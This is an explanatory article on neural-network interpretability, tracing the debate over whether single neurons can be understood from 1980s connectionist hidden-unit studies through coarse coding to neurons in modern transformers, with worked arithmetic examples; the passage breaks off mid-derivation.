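# Can single neurons in a neural network be understood? The question from 1980s connectionism to 2026

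## What it would mean to understand a single neuron

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic units, called neurons by analogy with the brain, with weighted connections between them. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Anyone with access to the finished network can print out every weight and every intermediate number and still not know how it gets from input to answer.

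Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how neural networks work. One of its oldest questions is whether a single neuron in a trained network has a meaning that a person can state, such as "snow" or "French text". Researchers have given opposite answers since the 1980s. Some of their disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same words while testing different things.

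### What a neuron computes

A neuron receives numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, $b$), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result, $a$, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A nonlinear function like this is necessary because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, so without one, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new.

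In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) calculate the output of a layer of three neurons, without biases, for the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The second neuron's activation is 1.57. The third neuron has only negative weights, so its sum is negative, about −3.02, and ReLU sets it to 0. The layer's output, rounded, is (0.67, 1.57, 0).

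In most networks, several such layers stand between input and output, and the units in them are called hidden units. The designer decides what the input and output units stand for, but training determines what the hidden units stand for, so the question of what a neuron means is almost always about hidden units. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the procedure that made this training practical. It compares the network's actual output with the desired one and repeatedly changes the weights to shrink the difference. They reported that hidden units then "come to represent important features of the task domain", though nobody had specified which features. In a companion chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, they observed that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and has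 to use the coding that the outside world supplies.

The list (0.67, 1.57, 0) is also a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. For each input to the network, a layer of a thousand neurons gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Reading one neuron means reading one coordinate of that point. We can just as well read a weighted combination of coordinates, called a direction, which measures how far the point lies along some slanted line. With the weights (1, 1, 0), the point above scores 0.67 + 1.57 = 2.24. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is not zero.

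The usual reason for expecting the neuron axes to be better places to look than the infinitely many directions between them is the nonlinearity. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the axes before applying it would change what the layer computes. The architecture therefore distinguishes these axes from other directions, and researchers call them a privileged basis. This encourages features, the properties of the input that the network represents, to line up with neurons during training, but does not guarantee that they will.

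### One concept per neuron, or several

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, began from the most straightforward scheme, one computing element for each thing to represent, and called it a local representation. In a distributed one, a concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Here are both kinds of code for three concepts and three neurons that are either on (1) or off (0):

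| Concept | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| bus | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

Under the local code, "cat" is a complete description of what neuron 1 represents. A neuron like this, which responds to only one concept, is called monosemantic. Under the distributed code, neuron 2 is on for both cats and buses. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

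But neuron 1 in the right-hand column is on for cats and dogs, and a person would readily label it "pet". So a neuron can take part in a distributed code for particular animals and still be monosemantic with respect to a broader concept. Whether two things "seem unrelated" depends partly on who is looking and which concepts they already have words for. This makes "polysemantic" a less precisely defined term than "activation" or "weight", and it is partly why people disagree about how many neurons are polysemantic.

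The distributed code also represents "cat", as a direction, although no single neuron stands for it. Along the direction with weights (1, 1, −1), a cat scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, while a dog scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and a bus scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The connectionists of the 1980s had positive reasons to prefer such codes. The later hypothesis of superposition goes further and holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

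### The cell that stands for one's grandmother

Neuroscientists had been arguing about the same choice in brains since the 1960s. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in 1967 proposed "gnostic" neurons for complex things such as faces, hands and emotional expressions. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, who had not heard of Konorski's proposal, told his students at M.I.T. a tall tale about a neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, seen from any angle or in any medium. The surgeon destroys all of them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards Portnoy still understands what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he no longer remembers his own mother. The surgeon then moves on to "grandmother cells", which gave the idea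 its name.

In *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow (1972) proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, stated as five dogmas. The two most relevant here are that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible, and that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each matching a pattern of events about as complex as one a word can name. This differs from the idea of a grandmother cell, a single cell that represents a whole percept. According to Gross, Barlow thought a percept had too many aspects for one cell to represent, and proposed a handful of "cardinal" cells instead. The recordings available by 2002 fitted an intermediate position rather well. Gross and his colleagues had found cells in the monkey's temporal cortex that fired selectively to faces, but even the most selective of them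 usually fired, more weakly, to a variety of individual faces. Selectivity is the degree to which a cell responds more to one class of input than to others, and the grandmother cell is its extreme case.

A local code need not be fragile, because many cells can do the same job. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of such cells, and losing one or two would have changed nothing. A highly selective cell might not do any job, however. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) raised this doubt and found no reported case of a patient who lost recognition of a single, highly familiar object.

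### Three claims that people run together

The claim that we can understand a neuron may mean that a person can describe what activates it, or that a person can describe its effect on the network's output. Or it may mean that enough descriptions of single neurons would together explain how the network works.

A neuron can have a clear pattern of activation without a clear effect, or the reverse. For example, a neuron may respond selectively to pictures of snow but have almost no effect on the network's output because its outgoing weights are all near zero. Another may reliably make a language model more likely to write the word "however" but activate in a mix of contexts that nobody can summarise.

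By far the most ambitious promise is that understanding single neurons will help explain the whole network. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a simple approach, which is to first understand what the individual components are doing. Suppose someone does that perfectly and finds one neuron that responds to stripes and another that responds to horse shapes. A later unit that adds the two and subtracts a threshold will detect zebras. Neither description mentions zebras, so a reader who wants to find them also needs the weights between the units. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object to the reading of isolated neurons itself. They argue that it assumes a one-to-one match between neurons and properties, which they liken to Konorski's gnostic cell, and that nothing guarantees this match. The objection is sound,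 but it leaves open how often the match holds in a given network, which only measurement can settle.

### How to test a neuron

The simplest way to learn what activates a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and look at those that produce the highest activations. With image networks, one can also start from noise and adjust the image to raise the activation as high as possible. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for the top inputs to neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, using a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. For one neuron, the top excerpts all dealt with reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by reward, and a person and an automatic explainer wrote much the same description of the neuron.

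Choi and colleagues also graded the descriptions. A second model, given only the description, predicted the neuron's activation at each token of new text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For the reinforcement-learning neuron, the machine's description scored 0.83 and the person's scored 0.74.

This test can mislead because it considers only a neuron's highest activations. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 1.0 on cats and 0.6 on buses. The twenty top inputs may all be cats, and a person who reads only those will call the neuron monosemantic. The grading does little to catch this mistake, since Choi and colleagues scored each description on twenty top-activating excerpts and only five random ones. They acknowledge that neurons that mattered for some behaviour of the model sometimes had activations below the range their descriptions covered.

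To find a neuron's effects, researchers can use ablation, which means removing the neuron's contribution and seeing what changes. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a network that classifies scenes, in which zeroing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. The result of an ablation depends on what value replaces the neuron's activation. If a later unit weights the three neurons in the earlier example layer, (0.67, 1.57, 0), by 1, 0.5 and 2, the weighted sum is 0.67 + 0.785 + 0 = 1.455. Setting the second neuron to zero lowers the sum to 0.67, a loss of 0.785. But if that neuron's average over many inputs is 1.2, replacing its activation with the average lowers the sum only to 1.27, a loss of 0.185. Zeroing measures everything the neuron contributes, while averaging measures what it contributes on this input beyond its usual level. Averaging also avoids pushing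 the network into a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The third neuron has the largest weight, but zeroing it changes nothing here because it was already off.

A null result from ablation is hard to read for another reason, the one in Lettvin's story: other neurons may carry the same information.

The opposite intervention is to force a neuron on when it would have been off. Feucht and Bau report that in a network that draws pictures of churches, switching on "door" units at a chosen spot made the network draw a door there. This worked only where a door made sense, and switching on the same units in the sky produced no door. So "these units draw doors" fairly describes their effect in a wall, but whether the effect appears also depends on the rest of the network.

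### Where the neurons are in a transformer

Large language models are transformers, and in a transformer it is surprisingly easy to look for neurons in the wrong place. The model keeps a running vector for each token of the text, the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens; then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each block adds its result to the stream:

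$$\text{stream after the layer} = \text{stream before} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The neurons are inside the MLP. It first maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, the hidden activations, and applies a nonlinearity to them one by one. Each coordinate of that list is a neuron. In Llama the formula differs a little from the textbook one, because each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input $z$ and multiplies them:

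$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot z)\,(u_i \cdot z)$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation can be negative because the second factor can be, so a description of a neuron has to cover both its positive and negative activations. Choi and colleagues found a neuron whose most positive activations were on mentions of the East Coast and similar phrases, and whose most negative were on places in the Pacific Northwest.

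The MLP then turns the hidden activations back into a vector of the stream's length. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes this step, leaving out biases, as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP output} = h_1v_1 + h_2v_2 + \dots + h_nv_n$$

Every neuron has its own fixed vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Zeroing the neuron removes this term, which is the neuron's whole effect on the stream at that layer. Its effect on the network's output also depends on how later layers use the addition, as suggested by the image generator in which activating door neurons in the sky produced no doors.

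Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, stress the difference between an MLP's hidden activations and its output. Researchers have called the coordinates of both "neurons", but only the hidden activations pass through a nonlinearity coordinate by coordinate, so only they have a privileged basis. The output is a sum of vectors that generally don't align with the coordinate axes, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. Earlier studies that compared neurons with learned substitutes had often used the output, which put neurons at a disadvantage.

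Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the same 458,752, but also treats the coordinates of the attention block's internal vectors as neurons, which adds nearly 200,000 more. In image networks, "neuron" usually means a filter that the network slides across the whole picture, producing a map of activations instead of a single number. The networks in which researchers first tried to interpret hidden units had neither complication, and had few enough units for one person to inspect them all.

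## Hidden units read by hand, 1986–1989

In 1981 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published the interactive activation model, a simulation of how people recognise printed words. It has nodes for the strokes that make up letters, for each letter in each position of a four-letter word, and for whole words. The node for an initial T excites the nodes for words that begin with T and inhibits the other word nodes. The word nodes also excite the nodes for the letters they contain. McClelland and Rumelhart used this feedback to explain why people identify a letter more accurately inside a word than on its own. They labelled every node before they ran the program, so they did not have to work out afterwards what each one meant.

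In their chapter on backpropagation, Rumelhart and colleagues counted this model among those that simply assume an internal representation because it seems reasonable on prior grounds. This was one way to work around the lack of a good learning rule for hidden units. Backpropagation supplied the rule, but the hidden units no longer came with labels. After training, a researcher had a working network and its weights, and had to find out what the hidden units had learned to do.

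### Two units that detect symmetry

The clearest case is a network with six inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output that should be on when the input pattern is symmetric about its midpoint. The first input gives no evidence about symmetry unless the sixth is also known, so the network cannot detect symmetry by adding up evidence from separate inputs and needs hidden units.

In their *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues gave the network two hidden units and random starting weights between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the weights from the inputs were these (the letters A and B are added here):

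| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Hidden unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Each unit passes its sum through the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit has a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit:

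$$\text{output} = \sigma(6.4 - 8.8\,h_A - 8.8\,h_B)$$

Both hidden units have a negative bias. We can treat it as −1 to simplify the arithmetic, since the design does not depend on the exact value.

When the input is the symmetric pattern 101101, unit A receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and unit B also receives 0. With the bias, each has a sum of −1 and an activation of about 0.27, which counts as off. The two activations add up to about 0.54, so the output unit's sum is 6.4 − 8.8 × 0.54, or about 1.7. Its activation is therefore 0.84, and the network classifies the pattern as symmetric.

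Switching off the fourth input gives 101001. Unit A now receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 14.2 = 7.2. Its sum is 6.2, and its activation rises to almost 1. Unit B receives −7.1 and stays at almost 0. Unit A suppresses the output unit, whose sum falls to about −2.4 and whose activation falls to 0.08.

The sizes of the weights matter as much as their signs. If all three weights on the left were 5 and all three on the right were −5, the pattern 100010 would give 5 − 5 = 0, and the network would classify it as symmetric. The trained network's weights have sizes roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so the eight possible left halves contribute eight different amounts to unit A: −3.6, 0, 3.6, 7.2, 10.6, 14.2, 17.8 and 21.4. Only the mirror-image right half cancels each amount. Two units are necessary because a mismatch can push the sum in either direction, and a logistic unit with a negative bias comes on only for a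 positive sum. Unit A responds to mismatches that make its sum positive, and unit B responds to the others.

So we understand this network completely, but nobody already had a word for what unit A detects. If we score each half of the pattern using the weights 14.2, −3.6 and 7.2 from the outside inwards, unit A is on when the left half scores higher than the right. The network as a whole detects symmetry, which shows up in the hidden layer only as both units being off.

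The usual method of looking at a unit's strongest inputs would have been misleading here. The pattern 101010 gives unit A its largest sum, 14.2 + 7.2 + 3.6 = 25, and someone who saw only that pattern might well conclude that the unit detects alternation. The weights, which are few enough to check, show that it doesn't.

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in the chapter that they were surprised to find two hidden units always enough, and that the learned solution was much more elegant than any they had considered. The network in the chapter started from different random weights, yet it reached the same arrangement of opposite signs and doubling sizes after 1,208 presentations of each pattern.

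### Counting, and a unit with four messages

Some of the other small networks in the chapter had hidden units that were easier to interpret. In the parity problem, the output should be on when an odd number of inputs is on. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the principle of the learned solution with a simplified network in which the first hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. Each unit can be described in a few words. Their weights to the output alternate between +1 and −1, so the output unit receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 with three inputs on and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 with four. In the run they report in detail, with four inputs and four hidden units, the number of active hidden units matched the number of inputs that were off. The scheme was the same, but labels based on the simplified diagram would have been backwards.

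A unit that was harder to interpret came from a network they had deliberately made awkward. Two inputs fed a single hidden unit, so all information about the input had to pass through that unit's activation. The network had to distinguish four input patterns. After training, one input alone drove the unit fully on and the other alone drove it fully off. With both on, its activation lay between 0 and 0.5, and with neither on it was slightly above 0.5. The next layer turned these four levels back into separate patterns.

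One of the two inputs is the correct answer to "What turns this unit on?", but it accounts for only one of the four things the unit conveys. Rumelhart and colleagues found that hidden units tended towards extreme values because the logistic function flattens at both ends, but that training produced graded values when the problem required them.

### The family trees

A person could work out a solution to each of these problems with pencil and paper. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, chose a task closer to factual knowledge. He drew up two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Together the trees contain 104 facts of the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), using twelve relationship terms such as father, niece and aunt. The network receives the first two terms and has to supply the third. Given Colin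 and "has aunt", it should turn on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

The input has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, one for each name or term. The person units feed a group of 6 hidden units, and the relationship units feed another group of 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, again one per person. Since every person has a separate input unit, the input doesn't encode that Colin is English, or young, or anybody's son. Hinton chose this coding to remove any cue that might suggest the right features. Hidden units could learn to represent such features only from the pattern of facts.

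He trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps and then drew the weights. Each of the six person units had a panel of 24 rectangles, white for positive weights and black for negative ones, with areas proportional to the sizes of the weights. The English people were in the top row, with their Italian counterparts directly below. The two rows match if the unit does not depend on nationality and have opposite colours if it does, so a reader can see the pattern without calculating anything.

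These panels are unusually informative because only one person unit is on at a time. When Colin's unit is on, the sum at a hidden unit in the first group is just the weight from Colin plus the bias. The panel therefore amounts to a full list of the hidden unit's responses to every person the network can take as input. With networks that take photographs or text, readers always have to wonder which inputs have been left out.

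Hinton interpreted unit 1 as encoding nationality. Most of the other units did not encode it, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar activation patterns across the six units. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Hinton did not interpret units 3, 4 and 5, but he noted that none of the six encoded a person's sex.

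That gap puzzled Hinton at first. Every relationship term he used determines the sex of person 2 (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of person 1 was redundant and training did not push the network to represent it. One of the six relationship units was entirely devoted to predicting the sex of person 2. Hinton thought that a term like "spouse", which leaves the answer's sex open, would have made the sex of person 1 useful to encode. The units' representations therefore depend on the questions the network has to answer as well as on the people in the trees.

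The network's answers on the four facts it had not seen give some support to these readings. Hinton trained it twice from different starting weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. (The *Nature* paper mentions only that it got the four right.) A method that relied on direct correlations between input and output would have done badly, since in training the person named in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer. In every test case the output also showed a slight tendency towards the corresponding person in the other tree. One would expect this if most of the representation is common to both families and nationality is a small addition to it. But Hinton did not run the direct test, which would have been to silence unit 1 and see whether English questions started to get Italian answers.

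The network has 30 hidden units, and both published displays of weights show only the first layer of 12. Hinton labeled four units, three that encode people and one that encodes relationships. He used an invented example to describe what a deeper unit might do. If person 1 is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, as "husband" does in these trees, the unit activates "old" for person 2. He called such a rule a micro-inference. This is a plausible account of the central layer, but he did not match any of its 12 units to a rule.

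### What a unit responds to and what it is for

By 1988 other researchers were analysing trained networks to learn about something outside the networks themselves. *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (Gorman and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a network trained for a practical task, telling the sonar echo of a metal cylinder on the sea floor from that of a rock of similar shape. Terrence Sejnowski had recently helped build NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. The sonar network took in 60 numbers describing how an echo's energy was spread over frequencies. Trained on 104 echoes, the best version classified about 90 per cent of another 104 correctly. Gorman and Sejnowski then traced features of the signal to patterns in the weights between the inputs and particular hidden units.

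These units were harder to interpret than those in the family-tree network, because a row of 60 weights means little to someone who does not know what in an echo distinguishes metal from rock. But people can learn to do this task by ear, so Gorman and Sejnowski could compare the network with trained listeners. They judged its performance and strategy to be comparable to the listeners'. The similarity in strategy is better evidence about the hidden units than the similarity in performance, because two quite different methods can be right equally often.

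David Zipser and Richard Andersen compared hidden units with living neurons. To reach for an object, an animal has to combine the position of its image on the retina with the direction of its eyes. If the image is 10 degrees left of centre while the eyes point 15 degrees right, the object is 5 degrees right of straight ahead. Andersen had recorded neurons in area 7a, part of the monkey's parietal cortex, that respond to a spot of light in one part of the visual field and respond more or less strongly depending on where the eyes are pointing. In their 1988 model, Zipser and Andersen trained a network to compute an object's position relative to the head from its position on the retina and the direction of the eyes, and the hidden units came to respond in much the same way as those neurons.

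A unit like this has no simple label because it responds to a mixture of the place on the retina and the direction of gaze, from which later units can work out the position of the object. The network showed that training on this computation produces such responses. Without a model, neurophysiologists looking at area 7a might have taken the dependence on gaze for a nuisance. The network did not show that monkeys acquire these responses by backpropagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues had said was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

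*Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) raised a deeper difficulty. A smoothly curved surface lit from one side shades gradually from light to dark, and people can judge its shape from the shading alone. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network with 27 hidden units to work out from an image of this shading how strongly and in which direction a surface curves. They then found each hidden unit's receptive field, as a physiologist would for a neuron.

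A visual neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where light affects it, along with the arrangement of light and dark that excites or inhibits it. Physiologists had been mapping receptive fields since the early 1950s, hoping to infer the brain's whole computation from the pieces. Hinton described the weights in his panels as each unit's receptive field in the space of people. Many neurons in the visual cortex have a receptive field with an elongated excitatory strip beside an inhibitory one, and the textbook interpretation was that they detect bars or edges.

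Lehky and Sejnowski's hidden units had receptive fields surprisingly like those of neurons that textbooks describe as bar and edge detectors. But the network was trained to determine the curvature of smoothly shaded surfaces, using images without bars or edges. A physiologist who recorded from these units without knowing the task would have mistaken them for edge detectors.

Lehky and Sejnowski examined the units' outgoing connections to find out what the units were for. They called the pattern of effects that a unit has on the units of the next stage its projective field. Units with similar receptive fields could serve different purposes, such as signalling the direction of the curvature or distinguishing a bulge from a hollow, depending on where their output went.

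Two hidden units with identical incoming weights and biases have the same activation on every input, so no experiment that records activations can tell them apart. If one excites the output for "convex" and the other the output for "horizontal", they still have different functions. The symmetry detector is an example of the reverse. Units A and B have opposite receptive fields and are never on together, but each has a weight of −8.8 to the output. Their projective fields are therefore identical, and both units suppress the answer "symmetric".

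Projective fields were simple to read in a network with one hidden layer, because a unit's outgoing weights lead straight to outputs that the designer has labelled. With more layers, the weights lead to other hidden units whose meaning is also unknown. Physiologists studying animals had an even harder task, because recording from a neuron does not show which other cells it influences.

### What made the reading possible

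In August 1989 *BYTE*, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, published *What's hidden in the hidden units?* (Touretzky and Pomerleau, 1989). For a few years it had been possible to answer that question by looking at the units themselves.

The most obvious reason these units could be read by hand is that the networks were small. The symmetry detector has 14 weights and three biases. The family-tree network has 576 weights, and the 216 in Hinton's displays fit into two figures. Knowing the tasks helped at least as much. Rumelhart and colleagues knew exactly what symmetry and parity are, so they could recognise a method of computing them. Hinton knew the family trees and could arrange his panels to make nationality easy to see. A feature that didn't match his arrangement would have been much harder to spot, which may be why units 3, 4 and 5 are hard to interpret.

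Hinton had also trained the network in a way that made it easier to read. After every update he reduced all the weights by 0.2 per cent, a procedure called weight decay. Weights that did nothing to reduce the error shrank towards zero, so the size of the remaining weights indicated how useful they were. The network could reach negligible error in 573 sweeps without decay, but he ran it for 1,500 with decay to get the weights he displayed.

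The procedure had a side effect, which Hinton pointed out. Weight decay in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights. If one unit does a job with a weight $w$, the cost is $w^2$. If two units share it with weights of half the size, the cost is

$$(0.5w)^2 + (0.5w)^2 = 0.5w^2$$

Weight decay sometimes split one role equally between two units with nearly the same weights. Both units may be easy to read, but each is only part of the network's representation.

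He was also careful about the word "means". He suggested specifying the set of people for whom a unit is active, rather than saying that activity in the unit means that a person is old. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and in a good set of units these divisions make the regularities easy to express. This description avoids what he called "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what "old" means. He admitted that the clean division was an idealisation, because units with intermediate activations have borderline cases.

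With 24 people, the set can be written out in full, but a network that takes in speech has endless possible inputs, so a human category has to replace the list. In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, Elman and Zipser (1988) found that some hidden units corresponded to traditional distinctions, like the one between vowels and consonants, while others were sensitive to features that phoneticians had no name for.

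Hinton would have liked to claim that the training facts implicitly contain the right way to generalise, and that the network had extracted it. Justifying that claim would take a general theory of how examples ought to be used, and he knew of none. He could show only that the procedure gave sensible results in particular domains, where people already knew what a sensible result looked like.

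## The argument that concepts belong to patterns, not units, 1981–1988

In 1986, the same year Hinton labelled four hidden units of his family-tree network, he and his colleagues published a general argument for codes in which no unit stands for a whole concept. They granted that a local code, which gives each concept its own unit, is easy to understand and build because the wiring mirrors the knowledge, but they objected mainly that it wastes units. They also limited their claim to codes within one module of a larger system. Mental images and sentence structures could occupy separate groups of units, for example, while two different images would be two patterns over the same group.

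### Broad units and exact positions

Suppose a network uses 100 units, each either on or off, to record where a dot lies in a square with sides of length 1. We can measure its accuracy by moving the dot in a straight line from one side to the other and counting the different patterns of activity that occur.

One way to encode a dot's position in the square with 100 units is to divide the square into 50 columns and 50 rows and give each column and row its own unit. A dot then turns on two units, and the network can distinguish 50 positions along each side. But two dots in different columns and rows turn on two column units and two row units, and the pattern does not show which column goes with which row. This ambiguity is called the binding problem. Giving each combination of column and row its own unit would solve it, but 100 units cover only a 10 × 10 grid, so the network could distinguish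 only 10 positions along each side.

Hinton and colleagues proposed coarse coding instead. Each unit covers a large circular zone and is on whenever the dot is inside it. The zones overlap, and their centres lie at random. The pattern of activity changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. If the zones have radius $r$, the dot passes through every zone whose centre lies within $r$ of its path, which means in a strip of width $2r$. With $n$ units, and ignoring the edges of the square, there are about $2rn$ such zones. The dot enters and leaves each of them, so the accuracy is roughly

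$$a \approx 2 \times 2rn = 4nr$$

| Code with 100 units | Positions distinguished along a line | Units on for one dot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 columns and 50 rows | 50 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 10 | 1 |
| Circles of radius 0.1 | about 40 | about 3 |
| Circles of radius 0.2 | about 80 | about 13 |

The whole code became more precise when every unit was made less precise. A grid of separate cells would need 80 × 80 = 6,400 units to match the last row. Larger circles help because a unit conveys the most information when it is on half the time. Each unit in the 100-unit grid is on for 1 per cent of dot positions and conveys about 0.08 bits, while a unit with a circle of radius 0.2 is on for about 13 per cent and conveys about 0.55 bits.

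For a feature that takes $k$ numbers to specify, the relation becomes

$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

When $k = 1$, accuracy does not depend on the radius, so broad units bring no gain. Specifying a short edge in three-dimensional space requires $k = 6$, and doubling the radius then multiplies the accuracy by $2^5 = 32$.

Each unit in this code has a meaning that a person can state exactly, which is that the dot is inside that unit's circle. But the circle covers an eighth of the square, and someone who recorded from that unit alone would think the network represented the dot's position only roughly. Hinton and colleagues suspected that physiologists had made this mistake. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to complex features often have large receptive fields, and the common interpretation was that the brain was starting to discard information about position. The large fields might instead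 help locate the feature precisely.

Coarse coding breaks down when dots in the square are too close together. Two dots turn on every unit whose circle contains either of them, and if the dots are close, many other pairs of positions turn on nearly the same units. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making the circles about as wide as the gaps between dots that are present at once.

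Using the code also has drawbacks. If the next layer simply adds up the effects of the active units, two neighbouring dots will affect it in nearly the same way. This is fine for most spatial tasks, where neighbours call for similar responses, but the layer can't treat neighbours as opposites. Imprecision also tends to build up when one coarse code drives another. Hinton and colleagues thought units would probably have to inhibit one another to prevent this, and left the problem for further research.

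### Words without word units

The same idea works for items that have no position in a space. Each unit stands for a set of items, and the network identifies an item by the sets it belongs to. The choice of sets matters. A toy example in the chapter uses strings that begin with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e*, and end in *g* or *f*, of which only *wig* and *leg* are words.

With one unit per letter, no choice of weights lets a single decision unit accept the words *wig* and *leg* but reject *weg* and *lig*. The weights for the letters in each word would have to add up to more than the threshold, and those for each nonword would have to fall short. But the two words together contain the same letters as the two nonwords together, so their totals are equal. Units for the pairs *wi* and *le*, plus one for the final *g*, solve the problem because each word turns on two of them and every other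 string turns on at most one.

Hinton and colleagues then considered the link between spelling and meaning, which seems to need one unit per word. This link is almost entirely arbitrary, so similar spellings must not produce similar meanings. They placed a layer of "word-set" units between the letters and the features of meaning. Each unit is active for $w$ different words and sends input to every feature that any of those words has. A feature becomes active only if every active word-set unit sends it input.

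Sometimes a feature that does not belong to the word will get through by chance. If a fraction $p$ of all words have the feature, and each word turns on $u$ word-set units, the probability of this is

$$f = \left[1 - (1-p)^{w-1}\right]^u$$

Suppose a given feature of meaning has a 0.01 chance ($p$) of belonging to any one word, and each word activates 40 word-set units ($u$). If each unit serves 80 words, the network needs half as many word-set units as there are words, and the chance of wrongly activating a given feature ($f$) is about 0.00000000004. With 160 words per unit, it needs a quarter as many units as words, and $f$ is still only about 0.0001. At 320 words per unit, $f$ rises to 0.19. So a distributed code can save units even where there are no regularities to exploit, as long as each feature of meaning is rare and each unit does not serve too many words.

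Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind on 20 words with random meanings. It had 20 word-set units, enough for one per word, but each word came to involve many of them. The network produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing any one word-set unit typically caused a few more errors on several words, rather than the loss of one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of another word. They compared this with deep dyslexia, in which a brain-damaged patient may read PEACH aloud as "apricot".

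Ablating these units one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered much, although everything that passes from spelling to meaning goes through them. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues added random noise to the connections, which cut the network's accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent, and then retrained it on only some of the words. The words they left out improved too, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. This could not happen if each word had its own unit, so they proposed such recovery as a sign of a distributed code, which can be tested for without interpreting any unit.

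### Turning the axes

A network might do without concept units for reasons of economy. A separate argument, from linear algebra, is that the units in some networks have no special status. Paul Smolensky, a theorist in the same group, discussed this argument, which relies on a change of axes, in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, a chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland's two-volume collection (1986). PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the group's name for its approach.

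Take a network with two hidden units and no nonlinearity. Their activations are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output is $3h_1 + h_2$. This matrix rotates the axes by about 37 degrees:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the activations are (2, 1), the rotated ones are (0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (1, 2). Applying $R$ to the incoming weights gives a second network whose hidden units have these rotated activations. Applying it to the outgoing weights as well turns (3, 1) into (1.8, 2.6). Both networks output 7, the first as 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 and the second as 1.8 × 1 + 2.6 × 2.

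The outputs agree for every input, because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing. If $V$ is the row of outgoing weights and $R^T$ is the reverse rotation, then

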